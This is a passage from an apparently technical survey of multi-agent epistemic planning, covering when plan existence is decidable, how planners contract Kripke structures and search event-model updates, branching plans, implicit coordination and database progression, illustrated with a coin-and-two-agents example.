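No program can always determine whether a plan exists for a problem described with event models. Bolander and Andersen proved this in 2011, and later proofs show that it remains true even under tight restrictions. But for some useful classes of problem, including the one the coin story belongs to, a program can always give the right answer.

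### The plan existence problem

A planning task consists of an initial epistemic state, a finite set of epistemic actions and a goal formula. A solution is a finite sequence of these actions, possibly with repetitions, in which each action is applicable when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. The *plan existence problem* is to determine whether a given task has a solution. It is *decidable* for a class of tasks if some program halts with the correct yes-or-no answer on every task in the class.

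At the start of the coin story, suppose the available actions are Anne's peek, her announcement and her secret turn. The goal is that the coin shows tails while Bob believes it shows heads (¬h ∧ □Bob h). From the observer's view, the announcement followed by the secret turn achieves this goal, so a plan exists. Without the secret turn, no plan exists, because neither of the other actions turns the coin over.

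A program can always check a proposed plan by computing the product updates one after another and then evaluating the goal. This can be slow, since each update may multiply the number of worlds. De Haan and van de Pol (2018) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that evaluating formulas about updates is PSPACE-complete for two agents with S5 knowledge, even if no action changes any facts.

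### Why a search may never end

A classical planner with *n* facts can reach at most 2ⁿ states. If it records the states it has visited, it eventually runs out of new ones and can report that no plan exists. With several agents, an epistemic planner may never run out of new states.

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals, a and b, are in separate camps and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General a has decided to attack at dawn and sends word to b, who sends the messenger back to confirm, and so on. The sender cannot tell whether the messenger arrives. Each delivery adds one world to the structure.

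| Deliveries | Worlds | What the generals know about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | b does not know of it |
| 1 | 3 | b knows, but a does not know that b knows |
| 2 | 4 | a knows that b knows, but b does not know that a knows this |
| 3 | 5 | b knows that a knows that b knows, but a does not know this |

Two event models, one for each direction, therefore generate infinitely many states. Suppose the goal is for the messenger to be in both camps at once. A person can see that this is impossible, but a program that only tries ever longer plans will keep finding new states and never stop.

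The problem can be decidable even when the set of states is infinite, because a program might be able to reason about all the states at once, as one can for this example. The undecidability proofs show that, for some classes of task, no program can correctly decide every task in the class.

### Running a computer inside a Kripke structure

Bolander and Andersen's proof turns Turing machines into planning tasks. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of instructions such as "in state q, if the cell contains x, write y, move right and enter state q′". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

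| Machine | Planning task |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape used so far | A world |
| The symbol in the cell | An atom true at that world |
| Neighbouring cells | Worlds with arrows between them, alternately Anne's and Bob's |
| The head and the machine's state | An atom true only at the head's world |
| An instruction | An event model |
| Halting | A goal formula |

The arrows have to alternate between agents because S5 arrows are transitive. If they were all Anne's, every world would have an arrow to every other, and the order of the cells would be lost. An extra atom at the head's world records whose arrow leads to the right.

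Each instruction becomes an event model with four events. For the instruction above, when Anne's arrow leads to the right, the events are as follows, with the atoms for direction left out.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | ¬q ∧ □Anne ¬q | None |
| Write | q ∧ x | The symbol becomes y and the head leaves |
| Move | ¬q ∧ ◇Anne q | The head arrives, in state q′ |
| Extend | q ∧ x ∧ □Anne q | The cell becomes blank, with the head on it in state q′ |

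"Move" applies to the cell to the right of the head, the only other world from which Anne's arrows lead to the head. If there is no such cell, "Extend" makes one. Suppose the machine starts in state q on a single blank cell v1, and its first instruction is to write 1, move right and enter q′.

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | New world |
|---|---|---|
| (v1, Keep) | No, the head is at v1 | none |
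| (v1, Write) | Yes | A cell containing 1 |
| (v1, Move) | No, the head is at v1 | none |
| (v1, Extend) | Yes, Anne's only arrow leads back to v1 | A blank cell with the head, in state q′ |

Anne cannot tell "Write" from "Extend" but Bob can, so only Anne has arrows between the two new worlds. The tape is now two cells long, and Bob's arrow will lead to the next cell on the right.

An action changes the tape only if its instruction matches the machine's state and the symbol under the head, so the planner can only run the machine. The goal, written ¬C ¬halt, is for the atom for the halting state to be true at some world reachable along the agents' arrows. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts. A program that decided whether a plan exists would therefore also decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

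### How little it takes

This first proof used actions that change facts. It also needed either common knowledge in the goal or a third agent, whose arrows reach every world on the tape in one step. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, removed these requirements. Their proof uses a machine that stores two whole numbers instead of a tape. The lengths of chains of worlds represent the numbers, so event models can change them by adding and deleting worlds, without changing facts. Two agents with S5 knowledge are enough to make the problem undecidable. S5 structures also satisfy the KD45 conditions, so the result holds for belief too.

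No program can determine for every initial state whether a plan exists, even when the actions and goal are fixed. Bolander and colleagues describe a 2018 proof of this by Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber that uses two agents, six atoms, three actions and one goal. A modeller therefore can't assume that plan existence is decidable just because a domain is small.

These proofs left open how deeply preconditions must nest beliefs for the problem to be undecidable. *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber, 2016) proved that depth 2 is enough, even without changes of fact. Depth 1 without changes of fact was then the only combination of depths still unsettled.

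Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled the question by proving that preconditions of modal depth 1 are enough to make plan existence undecidable. Simulating a machine is hard in this setting because actions cannot overwrite the machine's state and a precondition can only inspect worlds one arrow away. Achilleos therefore starts from a different undecidable problem, Post's correspondence problem. There are several kinds of block, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, and an unlimited supply of each kind. The task is to line up blocks so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. For example, a block with 0 above 01, followed by one with 10 above 0, spells 010 in both rows.

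A plan in Achilleos's construction has two stages.

1. **Building.** Each action adds one block by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for the top row and one for the bottom. No action can write a new symbol, so the initial state includes spare 0 worlds and 1 worlds for the actions to copy.
2. **Checking.** After an action that ends the first stage, each further action removes a 0 or a 1 from the end of both chains. If either chain ends in a different symbol, the action leaves a mark of failure that no later action can remove.

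The goal is true when both chains have been emptied without a failure, so a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds for two or more agents under any of the usual logics of knowledge and belief. It also holds for a single agent without negative introspection, meaning the agent may not know something and be unaware that it doesn't know it.

Moving beliefs from the preconditions to the postconditions does not make the planning task easier. Bolander and colleagues show how to replace a precondition such as □Anne h with a new atom. A preparatory action makes the atom true at exactly those worlds where □Anne h is true, and the main action then tests only the atom. The preparatory action has a postcondition of depth 1, so the new task is as hard as the old one.

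### One agent with perfect introspection

With one agent and S5 knowledge, plan existence is decidable whatever the actions are. Bolander and Andersen prove this by showing that the agent can be in only finitely many different states.

S5 arrows divide the worlds into groups. If two worlds in a group have the same facts, they are bisimilar, because the same worlds are reachable from both. The planner can therefore merge them. With *n* atoms, a group needs at most 2ⁿ worlds, so there are only finitely many possible groups.

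The coin alone has four states with a marked actual world, since the coin shows heads or tails and the agent either knows which or does not. With n facts, there are 2ⁿ choices for the actual world, and the agent either considers each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of facts possible or does not.

| Atoms | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,024 |
| 5 | about 69 billion |

If the planner does not know which world is actual, it may have to keep several groups at once, but the number of possible collections of groups is also finite. The program tries longer and longer plans, replaces each new state with its smallest bisimilar version, and skips any it has already seen. Eventually it either finds a plan or runs out of new states.

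With a second agent, two worlds in Anne's group can have the same facts but differ in what Bob believes, or in what Bob believes about Anne, and so on. The planner cannot merge these worlds, so each of the generals' messages produces a new state. Decidability also depends on negative introspection. Aucher and Bolander prove that single-agent planning is decidable for logics that combine positive and negative introspection, such as KD45, but undecidable for S4, which is S5 without negative introspection.

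### Actions that test only facts and change none

Some actions, such as peeking at a coin or announcing which side is up, have preconditions without belief operators and never change facts. If all actions are of this kind, plan existence is decidable for any number of agents. The structures can still grow without limit, but two properties of these actions greatly reduce the number of plans a program must consider.

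First, the order of the actions makes no difference, because whether an event can occur at a world depends only on the facts there, and these never change. If Anne peeks and announces heads, in either order, the result is the same single world. Order can matter if either restriction is dropped. Turning a coin changes a fact, so turning it before peeking gives a different result from turning it afterward. And if the announcement has the precondition □Anne h, Anne can make it only after she has peeked.

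Second, repeating an action eventually stops making a relevant difference. Let d be the depth of the goal and |α| the size of an action α, counting its events, arrows and formulas. After |α|ᵈ repetitions, one more does not change the truth value of any formula of depth d or less. The structure may keep growing, but this can affect only the truth values of deeper formulas.

A plan therefore reduces to a list of how many times to use each action. With three actions of size 10 and a goal of depth 2, each number lies between 0 and 100, so there are about a million lists to check. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) showed that exponential memory is enough to solve the problem. Charrier and colleagues reduced this to polynomial memory. Their method identifies each world by a short record of counts and works out the arrows as it needs them, so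 it never builds the final structure, which could be enormous.

### Other decidable cases

If actions can also change facts, but neither preconditions nor postconditions mention beliefs, the order of actions matters. The problem remains decidable for goals without the common knowledge operator. Bolander and colleagues prove this using finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. To check whether a sequence of events can occur from a given world, an automaton only has to store the current facts. A second automaton can read two such sequences side by side and determine whether an agent has an arrow between the resulting worlds. A program can then combine these into an automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal, and check whether it accepts any.

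The messages between the generals fall into this class, so a program can work out that the messenger will never be in both camps. All four steps of the coin story, including the secret turn, also belong to the class. But if the precondition of Anne's announcement is □Anne h instead of h, the announcement no longer does. Bolander and colleagues prove that adding public announcements of depth 1 to the class makes it undecidable whether a plan exists.

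The time needed also rises steeply with the depth of the goal. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) gives an upper bound on this time that is exponential for a goal of depth 0 and gains another exponential with each level of depth.

The problem also becomes decidable if actions cannot make structures grow. An action is *separable* if no two of its events can occur at the same world. Anne's peek is separable because one event requires heads and the other tails. The secret turn is not separable because both of its events can occur at any world, so it produced an extra world. A separable action gives each world at most one successor, so its preconditions can mention beliefs of any depth without making the problem undecidable. If the actions also do not change facts, each one either deletes a world or an arrow or does nothing, so a shortest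 plan cannot be longer than the size of the initial state.

### Where the border runs

The table collects these results. In an *NP-complete* problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so the PSPACE-complete cases are no harder by this measure. "Depth 0" means formulas contain no belief operators.

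| Agents | Preconditions | Changes of fact | Who notices | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, S5 | Any | Any | Any | Decidable | Bolander and Andersen |
| One, S4 | Any | None | Any | Undecidable | Aucher and Bolander |
| Any number | Any | None | Everyone | NP-complete | Maubert and colleagues |
| Any number | Any | Allowed | Everyone | PSPACE-complete | Maubert and colleagues |
| Any number | Separable | None | Any | NP-complete | Bolander and colleagues |
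| Any number | Separable | Allowed | Any | PSPACE-complete | Bolander and colleagues |
| Any number | Depth 0 | None | Any | PSPACE-complete | Charrier and colleagues |
| Any number | Depth 0 | Depth 0 | Any | Decidable | Bolander and colleagues |
| Two or more | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Any | Undecidable | Bolander and colleagues |
| Two or more | Depth 1 | None | Any | Undecidable | Achilleos |
| Two or more | Depth 1 | Depth 0 | Any | Undecidable | Bolander and colleagues |

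Bolander and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining structures that grow with preconditions that depend on beliefs. Either one alone leaves the problem decidable. This limits planners that deal with secrets, because secret actions make structures grow and people's reactions usually depend on what they believe. The survey has no separate entry for private communication and identifies this as a gap that matters for security applications.

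These results also assume that the planner chooses every action. Maubert and colleagues study what happens when an opponent moves too. With public announcements, adding an opponent makes the problem PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete. If two players must cooperate and each can act only on its own knowledge, the problem is undecidable even when preconditions and postconditions all have depth 0.

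### Restricting the logic, or replacing it

Most of the decidable classes above restrict the form of the actions. Burigana and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, instead add an axiom to S5 called knowledge commutativity:

□i □j φ → □j □i φ

If Anne knows that Bob knows something, then Bob must know that Anne knows it. Anything reachable by one of Bob's arrows followed by one of Anne's is therefore also reachable by one of Anne's followed by one of Bob's. Any path can be rearranged so that all of Anne's arrows come first, and transitivity then shortens it to one arrow for each agent, so common knowledge of φ between the two reduces to □Anne □Bob φ.

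The axiom rules out some ordinary situations, such as sending a message without being sure that it arrives. After the first message arrives, general b knows that a knows about the attack, but a does not know that b knows, and the axiom forbids this state.

Burigana and colleagues present the axiom as a way to make planning decidable, but short paths alone do not make the number of states finite. Suppose the worlds form a square grid. Anne cannot tell apart worlds in the same row, Bob cannot tell apart worlds in the same column, and p is true on and above the diagonal. This satisfies the axiom, yet no two worlds are bisimilar, however large the grid is. The finite search that works for one agent therefore cannot be used here, and the axiom is probably not enough without some limit on the actions.

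*Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (AAAI, January 2026) bases its approach on the situation calculus, an older logic of action. A *situation* is a history of actions. For example, do(turn, do(peek, S0)) is the situation that results from peeking and then turning the coin, starting in S0. For each fact, the modeller writes one axiom that specifies when it is true after an action. Heads is up after an action if the action turned a coin that showed tails, or if heads was already up and the action was not a turn. Knowledge depends on arrows between situations, much as in a Kripke structure. The full situation calculus includes first-order logic, which is undecidable, so a decidable planner still needs a restricted class of tasks even in this language.

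### What this means for a working planner

Even though the problem is undecidable, a program can find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. There are finitely many actions and every state is finite, so the program can try all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. But no program can report correctly in every case that there is no plan. After an hour without success, the user may not know whether the task is impossible or the shortest plan is very long.

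Bolander and Andersen consider this tolerable because a planner inside a robot or software agent would have a time limit anyway. A classical planner can also run out of time on a task that is decidable in principle. With one agent and just five atoms, there may be 69 billion states to search, so a guarantee that the program will eventually finish has little practical use.

The problem becomes decidable if the length of the plan is limited. A program can always determine, for example, whether there is a plan of at most 20 steps, and Bolander and colleagues show that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete if the limit is not vastly larger than the task. But no general formula can give a limit high enough for every task that has a plan. If one could, a program could settle every case by searching up to that limit, and the proofs rule that out.

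Undecidability is a property of a class of tasks, so a program may still prove that a particular task in the class has no plan. If the structures stay small, an exhaustive search will finish. Bolander and colleagues suggest running the method for separable actions on other tasks too, and stopping it if the structure starts to grow.

The proofs rely on agents who can nest beliefs without limit, which Burigana calls unrealistic in many practical settings. A planner can limit the depth of reasoning during its search, while a belief database with a fixed maximum depth has this limit built in. Such a database has finitely many possible entries and therefore finitely many states, so a classical planner can search them all.

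## How do planners search through event-model updates?

A planner that uses event models starts from the initial epistemic state, applies actions by product update and looks for a state where the goal is true. The simplest method is breadth-first search, which examines all one-step plans before any two-step plans.

1. Put the initial state in a queue and in a list of visited states.
2. If the queue is empty, report that no plan exists. Otherwise, remove the first state from the queue.
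3. If the goal is true in that state, return the actions that led to it.
4. For each applicable action, compute the product update. If the new state is not bisimilar to any visited state, add it to the queue and the list.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the earlier coin task, the goal is for the coin to show tails while Bob believes it shows heads. From the observer's view, none of Anne's three actions (peeking, announcing heads and secretly turning the coin) reaches the goal from the initial state. After the peek or the announcement, the coin still shows heads. After the turn, it shows tails, but Bob has no opinion. The planner then applies the actions to each of the three resulting states and finds that the announcement followed by the turn reaches the goal. No plan is shorter, because the search has already tried every one-action plan.

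This method has two weaknesses. An action with *m* events can turn a structure with |W| worlds into one with |W| × m worlds, so *k* such actions can produce |W| × mᵏ worlds. The planner must also compare each new state with every visited one. Two equivalent states may differ in the number and names of their worlds, so each comparison is a bisimilarity test. For 10,000 states, that is about 50 million tests.

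### Merging duplicate worlds

Suppose Bob keeps leaving the room and knows that Anne may look into the box while he is away. Each absence is an action with three possible events: Anne looks and sees heads, she looks and sees tails, or she does not look. Only Anne can tell the events apart. Two of the three can occur at each world, so each absence doubles the number of worlds. The two initial worlds become 2,048 after ten absences, although four would be enough, because the coin shows heads or tails and Anne either knows which or does not.

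*Partition refinement* finds such duplicates. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan published the standard algorithm in 1987, and Burigana describes how epistemic planners use it.

1. Put worlds with the same facts in the same group.
2. For each world, note its facts and which groups each agent's arrows lead to. This is the world's *signature*.
3. Split any group whose members have different signatures.
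4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits.
5. Make one world out of each group. An agent has an arrow from one new world to another if it had an arrow from any member of the first group to any member of the second.

After two absences there are eight worlds. Let h0 be the heads world where Anne never looked, h1 and h2 the ones where she looked only the first or only the second time, and h12 the one where she looked both times. The tails worlds are t0, t1, t2 and t12. Anne has arrows in both directions between h0 and t0, and every world has an arrow to itself for her. Bob has arrows from every world to every world. The algorithm starts with the heads worlds in group 1 and the tails worlds in group 2, which gives these signatures:

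| Worlds | Coin | Anne's arrows lead to groups | Bob's arrows lead to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h12 | heads | 1 | 1, 2 |
| h0 | heads | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| t1, t2, t12 | tails | 2 | 1, 2 |
| t0 | tails | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Both groups split in two. None of the four resulting groups splits in the next round, so the algorithm stops and returns a structure with four worlds. Two worlds are now in the same group exactly when they are bisimilar. If the planner also deletes worlds that are unreachable from the actual world, the result is the smallest structure bisimilar to the original, called its *bisimulation contraction*.

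Product update preserves bisimilarity, so the planner can contract the structure after every action. In this example, it then stores at most four worlds however often Bob leaves, although it must build eight before merging them. Contraction does not help when the extra worlds differ in what somebody believes. For example, each message delivered between the two generals creates a world that cannot be merged with any other.

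### Turning the comparison into a lookup

If Anne looks during Bob's first absence, his second absence changes nothing. The contracted structures before and after the second absence have the same four worlds, but the program may have named or ordered them differently, so it would still need a bisimilarity test to detect that the structures match.

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann removed this test in 2021 with *ordered partition refinement*, which they developed for robots that work with people. The algorithm gives each group a number and writes the signature of a world w as a set:

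σ(w) = V(w) ∪ {(i, n) : agent i has an arrow from w to a world in group n}

In each round, it sorts the signatures in a fixed order and renumbers the groups to match. The numbers therefore depend only on facts and arrows, not on the worlds' original names or the actions that produced those worlds. In the final structure, each world's name is the number of its group.

Under one such ordering, world 1 could be "heads, and Anne knows", world 2 "heads, and Anne does not know", and so on for tails. The planner gets the same structure after one absence as after two. In general, bisimilar states have identical contractions, so the planner can store the contractions in a hash table and check whether a new one is already there with a single lookup, however many states it has visited.

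### How EFP 2.0 stores states

EFP 2.0 (Fabiano et al., 2020) is a breadth-first planner for actions written in mA∗. One version contracts Kripke structures and checks for visited states. The other represents states as possibilities, each of which assigns a truth value to each atom and a set of possibilities to each agent.

The secret turn of the coin shows how possibilities save work. Before the turn, it is common knowledge that the coin shows heads, and a single possibility *u* describes this.

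| Possibility | Coin | Anne considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (before the turn) | heads | u | u |
| v (after the turn) | tails | v | u |

Product update has to copy the old world because Bob's beliefs don't change. With possibilities, the planner creates only v and points Bob's entry to the stored u. Burigana lists this reuse as an advantage of the possibility version, which was also faster. Checking for visited states still takes a lot of computation in EFP 2.0.

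Symbolic representations such as binary decision diagrams avoid listing the worlds at all. With ten coins in closed boxes, the formula ⊤ describes all 1,024 worlds because it allows every combination. Announcing that the first coin shows heads replaces ⊤ with h₁. A formula can also describe an agent's arrows by relating the facts at the two ends. If Anne can see only the first coin, she has an arrow between two worlds exactly when h₁ has the same truth value in both. Secret actions lengthen the formulas because they create worlds with the same facts but different beliefs, which need extra atoms to tell them apart.

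### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Contraction preserves the truth of every formula, however deeply it nests beliefs, as in what Anne believes Bob believes Anne believes. Many goals need much less depth, so *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner to formulas up to some depth *b* and discards whatever makes no difference at that depth.

These planners use b-bisimilarity, a weaker form of bisimilarity. Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if they have the same facts. They are (b + 1)-bisimilar if they have the same facts and, for every arrow from either world, the other has an arrow for the same agent that leads to a b-bisimilar world. In finite structures, two states are b-bisimilar exactly when they agree on all formulas of depth b or less.

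In the earlier three-world example, both agents know that the coin shows heads, but this is not common knowledge. The coin shows heads in u1 (the actual world) and u2, and tails in u3. Bob has arrows between u1 and u2, and Anne has arrows between u2 and u3. This model can shrink to one world if b is 1.

1. A formula of depth 1 looks at most one arrow beyond u1. The world u3 is two arrows away, so the planner deletes it.
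2. Only the facts at u2 matter, because the formula has no depth left when it gets there. They are the same as at u1, so u1 can stand in for u2.
3. The planner deletes u2 and redirects Bob's arrow from u1 to u1 itself.

The result is a single heads world with an arrow to itself for each agent, the same state as after Anne's announcement. It correctly represents what each agent believes about the coin but is wrong at depth 2, since it makes □Bob □Anne h true.

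Merging 1-bisimilar worlds would have left all three worlds in place. Anne knows that the coin shows heads at u1 but not at u2, so no two of the three are 1-bisimilar. The method above, which accounts for each world's distance from the actual one, comes from *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) by Bolander and Burigana. They prove that it gives a smallest possible state. But when a redirected arrow could point to any of several remaining worlds, the choice depended on how the worlds were named. *Canonical* b-contractions choose by comparing signatures, so b-bisimilar states have identical contractions and the planner can again use a lookup.

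#### Why the bound falls

An action whose conditions depend on beliefs can turn an error at depth 2 into an error at depth 1. Suppose a lamp in another room comes on if and only if Anne knows that the coin shows heads. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see the lamp. The event model has one event, which gives the atom "the lamp is on" the postcondition □Anne h.

In the original three-world state, the lamp comes on at u1 but not at u2. Bob considers both possible, so he does not know whether it is on. The contracted state has only one world, so Bob appears to know that the lamp is on. The contraction was reliable up to depth 1 before the action, but only about facts afterwards.

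The reduction axioms show that this loss is limited. If an action's preconditions and postconditions have depth at most *m*, the axioms translate a formula of depth *d* about the new state into a formula of depth at most *d* + *m* about the old one. Applying the action to two *b*-bisimilar states therefore gives states that are at least (*b* − *m*)-bisimilar. Peeking, announcing heads and turning the coin all have depth 0, so they never lower the bound.

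#### Searching with a rising bound

The planner starts with b equal to the depth of the goal and searches breadth-first. Each state has its own bound, which starts at b.

- The planner applies an action only if the action's depth does not exceed the state's bound.
- After an action of depth m, it lowers the bound by m if an earlier contraction lost information. If every contraction so far has been fully bisimilar to the original, the bound stays the same.
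- It discards a new state whose bound is below the depth of the goal, because it could no longer evaluate the goal reliably there.

If the planner finds no plan, it adds 1 to b and starts again. Each value of b allows only finitely many contracted states, so each round ends if the planner skips states it has already visited. Without that check, a round could run forever by repeating a harmless action.

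Bolander and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning that any plan it returns works in the original, uncontracted task. They also prove a form of completeness for the tree-search version: if a plan of at most *u* steps exists, the actions have depth at most *c* and the goal has depth *o*, then the search finds a plan when *b* = *cu* + *o*. For a five-step plan with actions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, a bound of 7 is always enough. This is consistent with the undecidability of plan existence, because the search may keep raising *b* forever if there is no plan.

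The number of states that the planner can distinguish at a given bound also limits the running time. With *p* atoms there are 2ᵖ possible worlds at depth 0. At depth b, a world's signature consists of its facts and, for each agent, a set of signatures of depth b − 1. If N_b is the largest possible number of signatures and there are *a* agents, then

N₀ = 2ᵖ and N_b = 2^(p + a × N_{b−1}).

For Anne, Bob and one coin, this gives 2 states at depth 0, at most 32 at depth 1 and at most 2⁶⁵, or about 37 quintillion, at depth 2. Each extra level adds another exponential, so the search runs in (b + 1)-EXPTIME. If the number of agents, the number of atoms and the bound are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but the constant may be enormous.

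The method is most useful when a shallow plan exists in a setting where beliefs become complicated. In a test problem called Switches, one agent must turn on several switches, each under a different colleague's supervision, without the other colleagues noticing. The full structure gets deeper with every switch, but the goal concerns only the switches, so the planner can start with b = 0, where every state shrinks to one world.

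The published version, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025), introduces a planner called DAEDALUS that uses this algorithm. DAEDALUS looks for a plan that requires the lowest reasoning depth, which may be longer than a plan that uses deeper beliefs. *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* instead limits how deeply agents reason about one another's descriptions of actions. Its algorithm rewrites questions about future states as questions about the initial state and returns a shortest plan.

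### Choosing which state to examine next

Breadth-first search ignores how close a state is to the goal. Best-first search gives each state a score, called a *heuristic*, and always expands the state with the best score. A simple heuristic counts how many parts of the goal are already true.

This can mislead the planner. In the coin example, the goal has two parts: the coin shows tails, and Bob believes it shows heads. Anne can begin by announcing heads, which makes the second part true, or by turning the coin, which makes the first part true. Both resulting states get the same score, but after the announcement she only needs to turn the coin, while after the turn she has to turn it back to heads, announce heads and turn it again.

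In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026) train a neural network to estimate how many steps a state is from the nearest goal state. A perfect estimate would be 1 for the state after the announcement and 3 for the state after the turn. They built the network into *deep*, a new version of EFP.

Their program produces training examples by exploring a problem depth-first up to a limit. It gives goal states the value 0 and adds 1 for each step as it backtracks. Every state it reaches becomes a separate example, so one run can produce tens of thousands.

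They use a graph neural network because Kripke structures are graphs. The network stores a list of numbers x_v for each world v and repeatedly updates it:

x_v ← f(x_v, Σ_u g(x_v, x_u, a_uv))

The sum runs over the neighbouring worlds u, and a_uv encodes the label of the arrow between u and v, including which agent the arrow belongs to. Training sets the functions f and g. Like a round of partition refinement, each update combines information about a world with information about the worlds its arrows connect it to. After several updates, x_v can reflect nested beliefs.

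Briglia and colleagues compare three ways to present the worlds to the network.

| Encoding | What it stores for each world | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic ID | A number assigned in order of first appearance | The same world can get different numbers in different runs |
| Hash | A number computed from the world's facts | Worlds that differ in one fact get unrelated numbers |
| Bitmask | One bit for each fact | Larger inputs, which need more training data and time |

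The hash encoding performed best. The graph also includes nodes for the goal formula, because without them the network could estimate distances only to the goal it was trained on.

A poor estimate can slow the search, and the resulting plan may not be the shortest. But the planner cannot accept a wrong plan, because it still computes the updates and checks the goal.

A planner can also discard states from which it cannot reach the goal. Fang and Lin (2025) look for *belief traps*, formulas that, once true, stay true. For example, if the only actions are truthful announcements and peeks, then "Bob knows that the coin shows heads" is a trap. A planner whose goal is for Bob to know that the coin shows tails can discard any state where this trap is true. A trap is also useful when it is part of the goal, because no later action can undo it once it is true.

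### Plans that branch

The searches described so far return a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose Anne is planning for herself and wants Bob to know which side of the coin is up. She cannot rely on announcing heads, because the coin may show tails, so she needs a plan with a branch. She peeks, then announces heads if the coin shows heads and tails if it shows tails.

To find such plans, the planner designates both worlds. The peek divides them into two groups that Anne can tell apart, and each group becomes a separate state to plan from.

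The search tree then has two kinds of node. At an OR node, Anne chooses an action, so one successful action is enough. At an AND node, the world determines the outcome, so the plan must succeed for every outcome.

| Node | Kind | When the planner marks it solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OR | The peek node below is solved |
| After choosing to peek | AND | Both outcomes below are solved |
| Anne saw heads | OR | Announcing heads reaches the goal |
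| Anne saw tails | OR | Announcing tails reaches the goal |

The planner works upwards from the states where the goal is true, marking nodes as solved. Both announcements achieve the goal, so it marks both outcomes of the peek as solved, then the peek itself, and then the start. The solved part of the tree is the plan.

For this to work, the modeller must designate both events of the peek. Burigana and Fabiano give a similar example in which Anne reads a letter from a university. However, their action designates only the event in which she learns that the university has admitted her. This choice suits an outside observer.

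Branching can make plans very large. For example, ten peeks at different coins may have 1,024 combinations of outcomes. The planner can save space by storing a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state, so that branches leading to the same state share the rest of the plan. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann compute such policies. Ordered partition refinement lets the planner store bisimilar states as one, so the policy assigns them all the same action.

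### Cooperating without agreeing on a plan

When several agents act, a plan that would reach the goal can still fail because one of them has no reason to carry out their part. Suppose Anne and Bob win a prize if Bob correctly calls which side of a coin is up. The coin shows heads, so "Bob calls heads" is a complete plan from the observer's view, but Bob does not know that this call will win.

In 2017, Thorsten Engesser and colleagues proposed *implicit coordination* for agents who share a goal but have not agreed on a plan. Each agent plans separately and accepts only plans in which everyone will understand, when their turn comes, that their action leads to the goal. Let ((a))φ mean "the agent who performs a knows that a is possible and that φ will be true afterwards". A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ with goal γ must then satisfy

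((a₁)) ((a₂)) … ((aₙ)) γ.

After Anne has peeked and seen heads, the planner can compare two continuations.

- **Bob calls heads immediately.** Bob's arrows lead to a heads world and a tails world, and calling heads loses in the second. He does not know that the call will win, so the planner rejects this plan.
- **Anne announces heads, then Bob calls heads.** Anne knows that the announcement is true and that it will leave Bob with only a heads world. From there he will know that calling heads wins, so the planner accepts this plan.

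Anne can foresee all this, and the corresponding branch for tails, before she peeks. She does not have to tell Bob what to do after the announcement, because he can work it out from his own view of the state. To check his part, the planner designates the worlds he considers possible at that point and searches from there. Burigana describes Engesser and colleagues' solver as distributed, meaning that each agent computes its own policy.

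Agents who plan separately can fail when there is more than one good plan. If Bob could also open the box himself, Anne might wait for him to do so while he waits for her to peek and tell him, even though both plans pass the test. The test also assumes that the agents' beliefs are true. If Anne secretly turns the coin over after her announcement, Bob still believes that calling heads will win, so he calls heads and loses.

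## How does a belief database change when an action occurs?

A belief database changes by additions and deletions, like a classical planner's list of facts, except that its entries are logically connected. For example, if Anne tells Bob that the coin shows heads, the planner must add "Bob believes heads" and also delete "Bob considers tails possible", because the two contradict each other.

### Progression

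*Progression* means computing a description of the state after an action from a description of the state before it. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter defined progression for the situation calculus and published the full account in 1997. Under their definition, the new database must support the same conclusions about the present and future as the old database together with the fact that the action occurred. In *How to Progress a Database II* (1995), they showed that STRIPS, the add-and-delete method of classical planning, is a way of computing progression.

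Progression is harder when a database can contain any logical sentence. Lin and Reiter conjectured that a simpler definition, which keeps the new database within first-order logic, can lose information. Vassos and Levesque (2013) proved this in *How to progress a database III*, but also showed that the simpler definition gives correct answers to a large class of questions. Belief databases for planning avoid the problem by allowing only a finite list of very simple entries.

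### Has the world changed, or was the belief wrong?

A database changes either through an *update*, because the world has changed, or through a *revision*, because the agent has learned something new about an unchanged world, perhaps that an old belief was wrong. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction in 1991 in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*.

In the earlier example, Bob believes that two coins match but does not know which way up they lie. He could then learn in two ways that the first coin shows heads. If someone tells him so, he should revise his beliefs and conclude that both coins show heads. If he watches someone place the first coin heads up, he should update his beliefs instead. The second coin lies as it did before, so he still does not know which way up it is.

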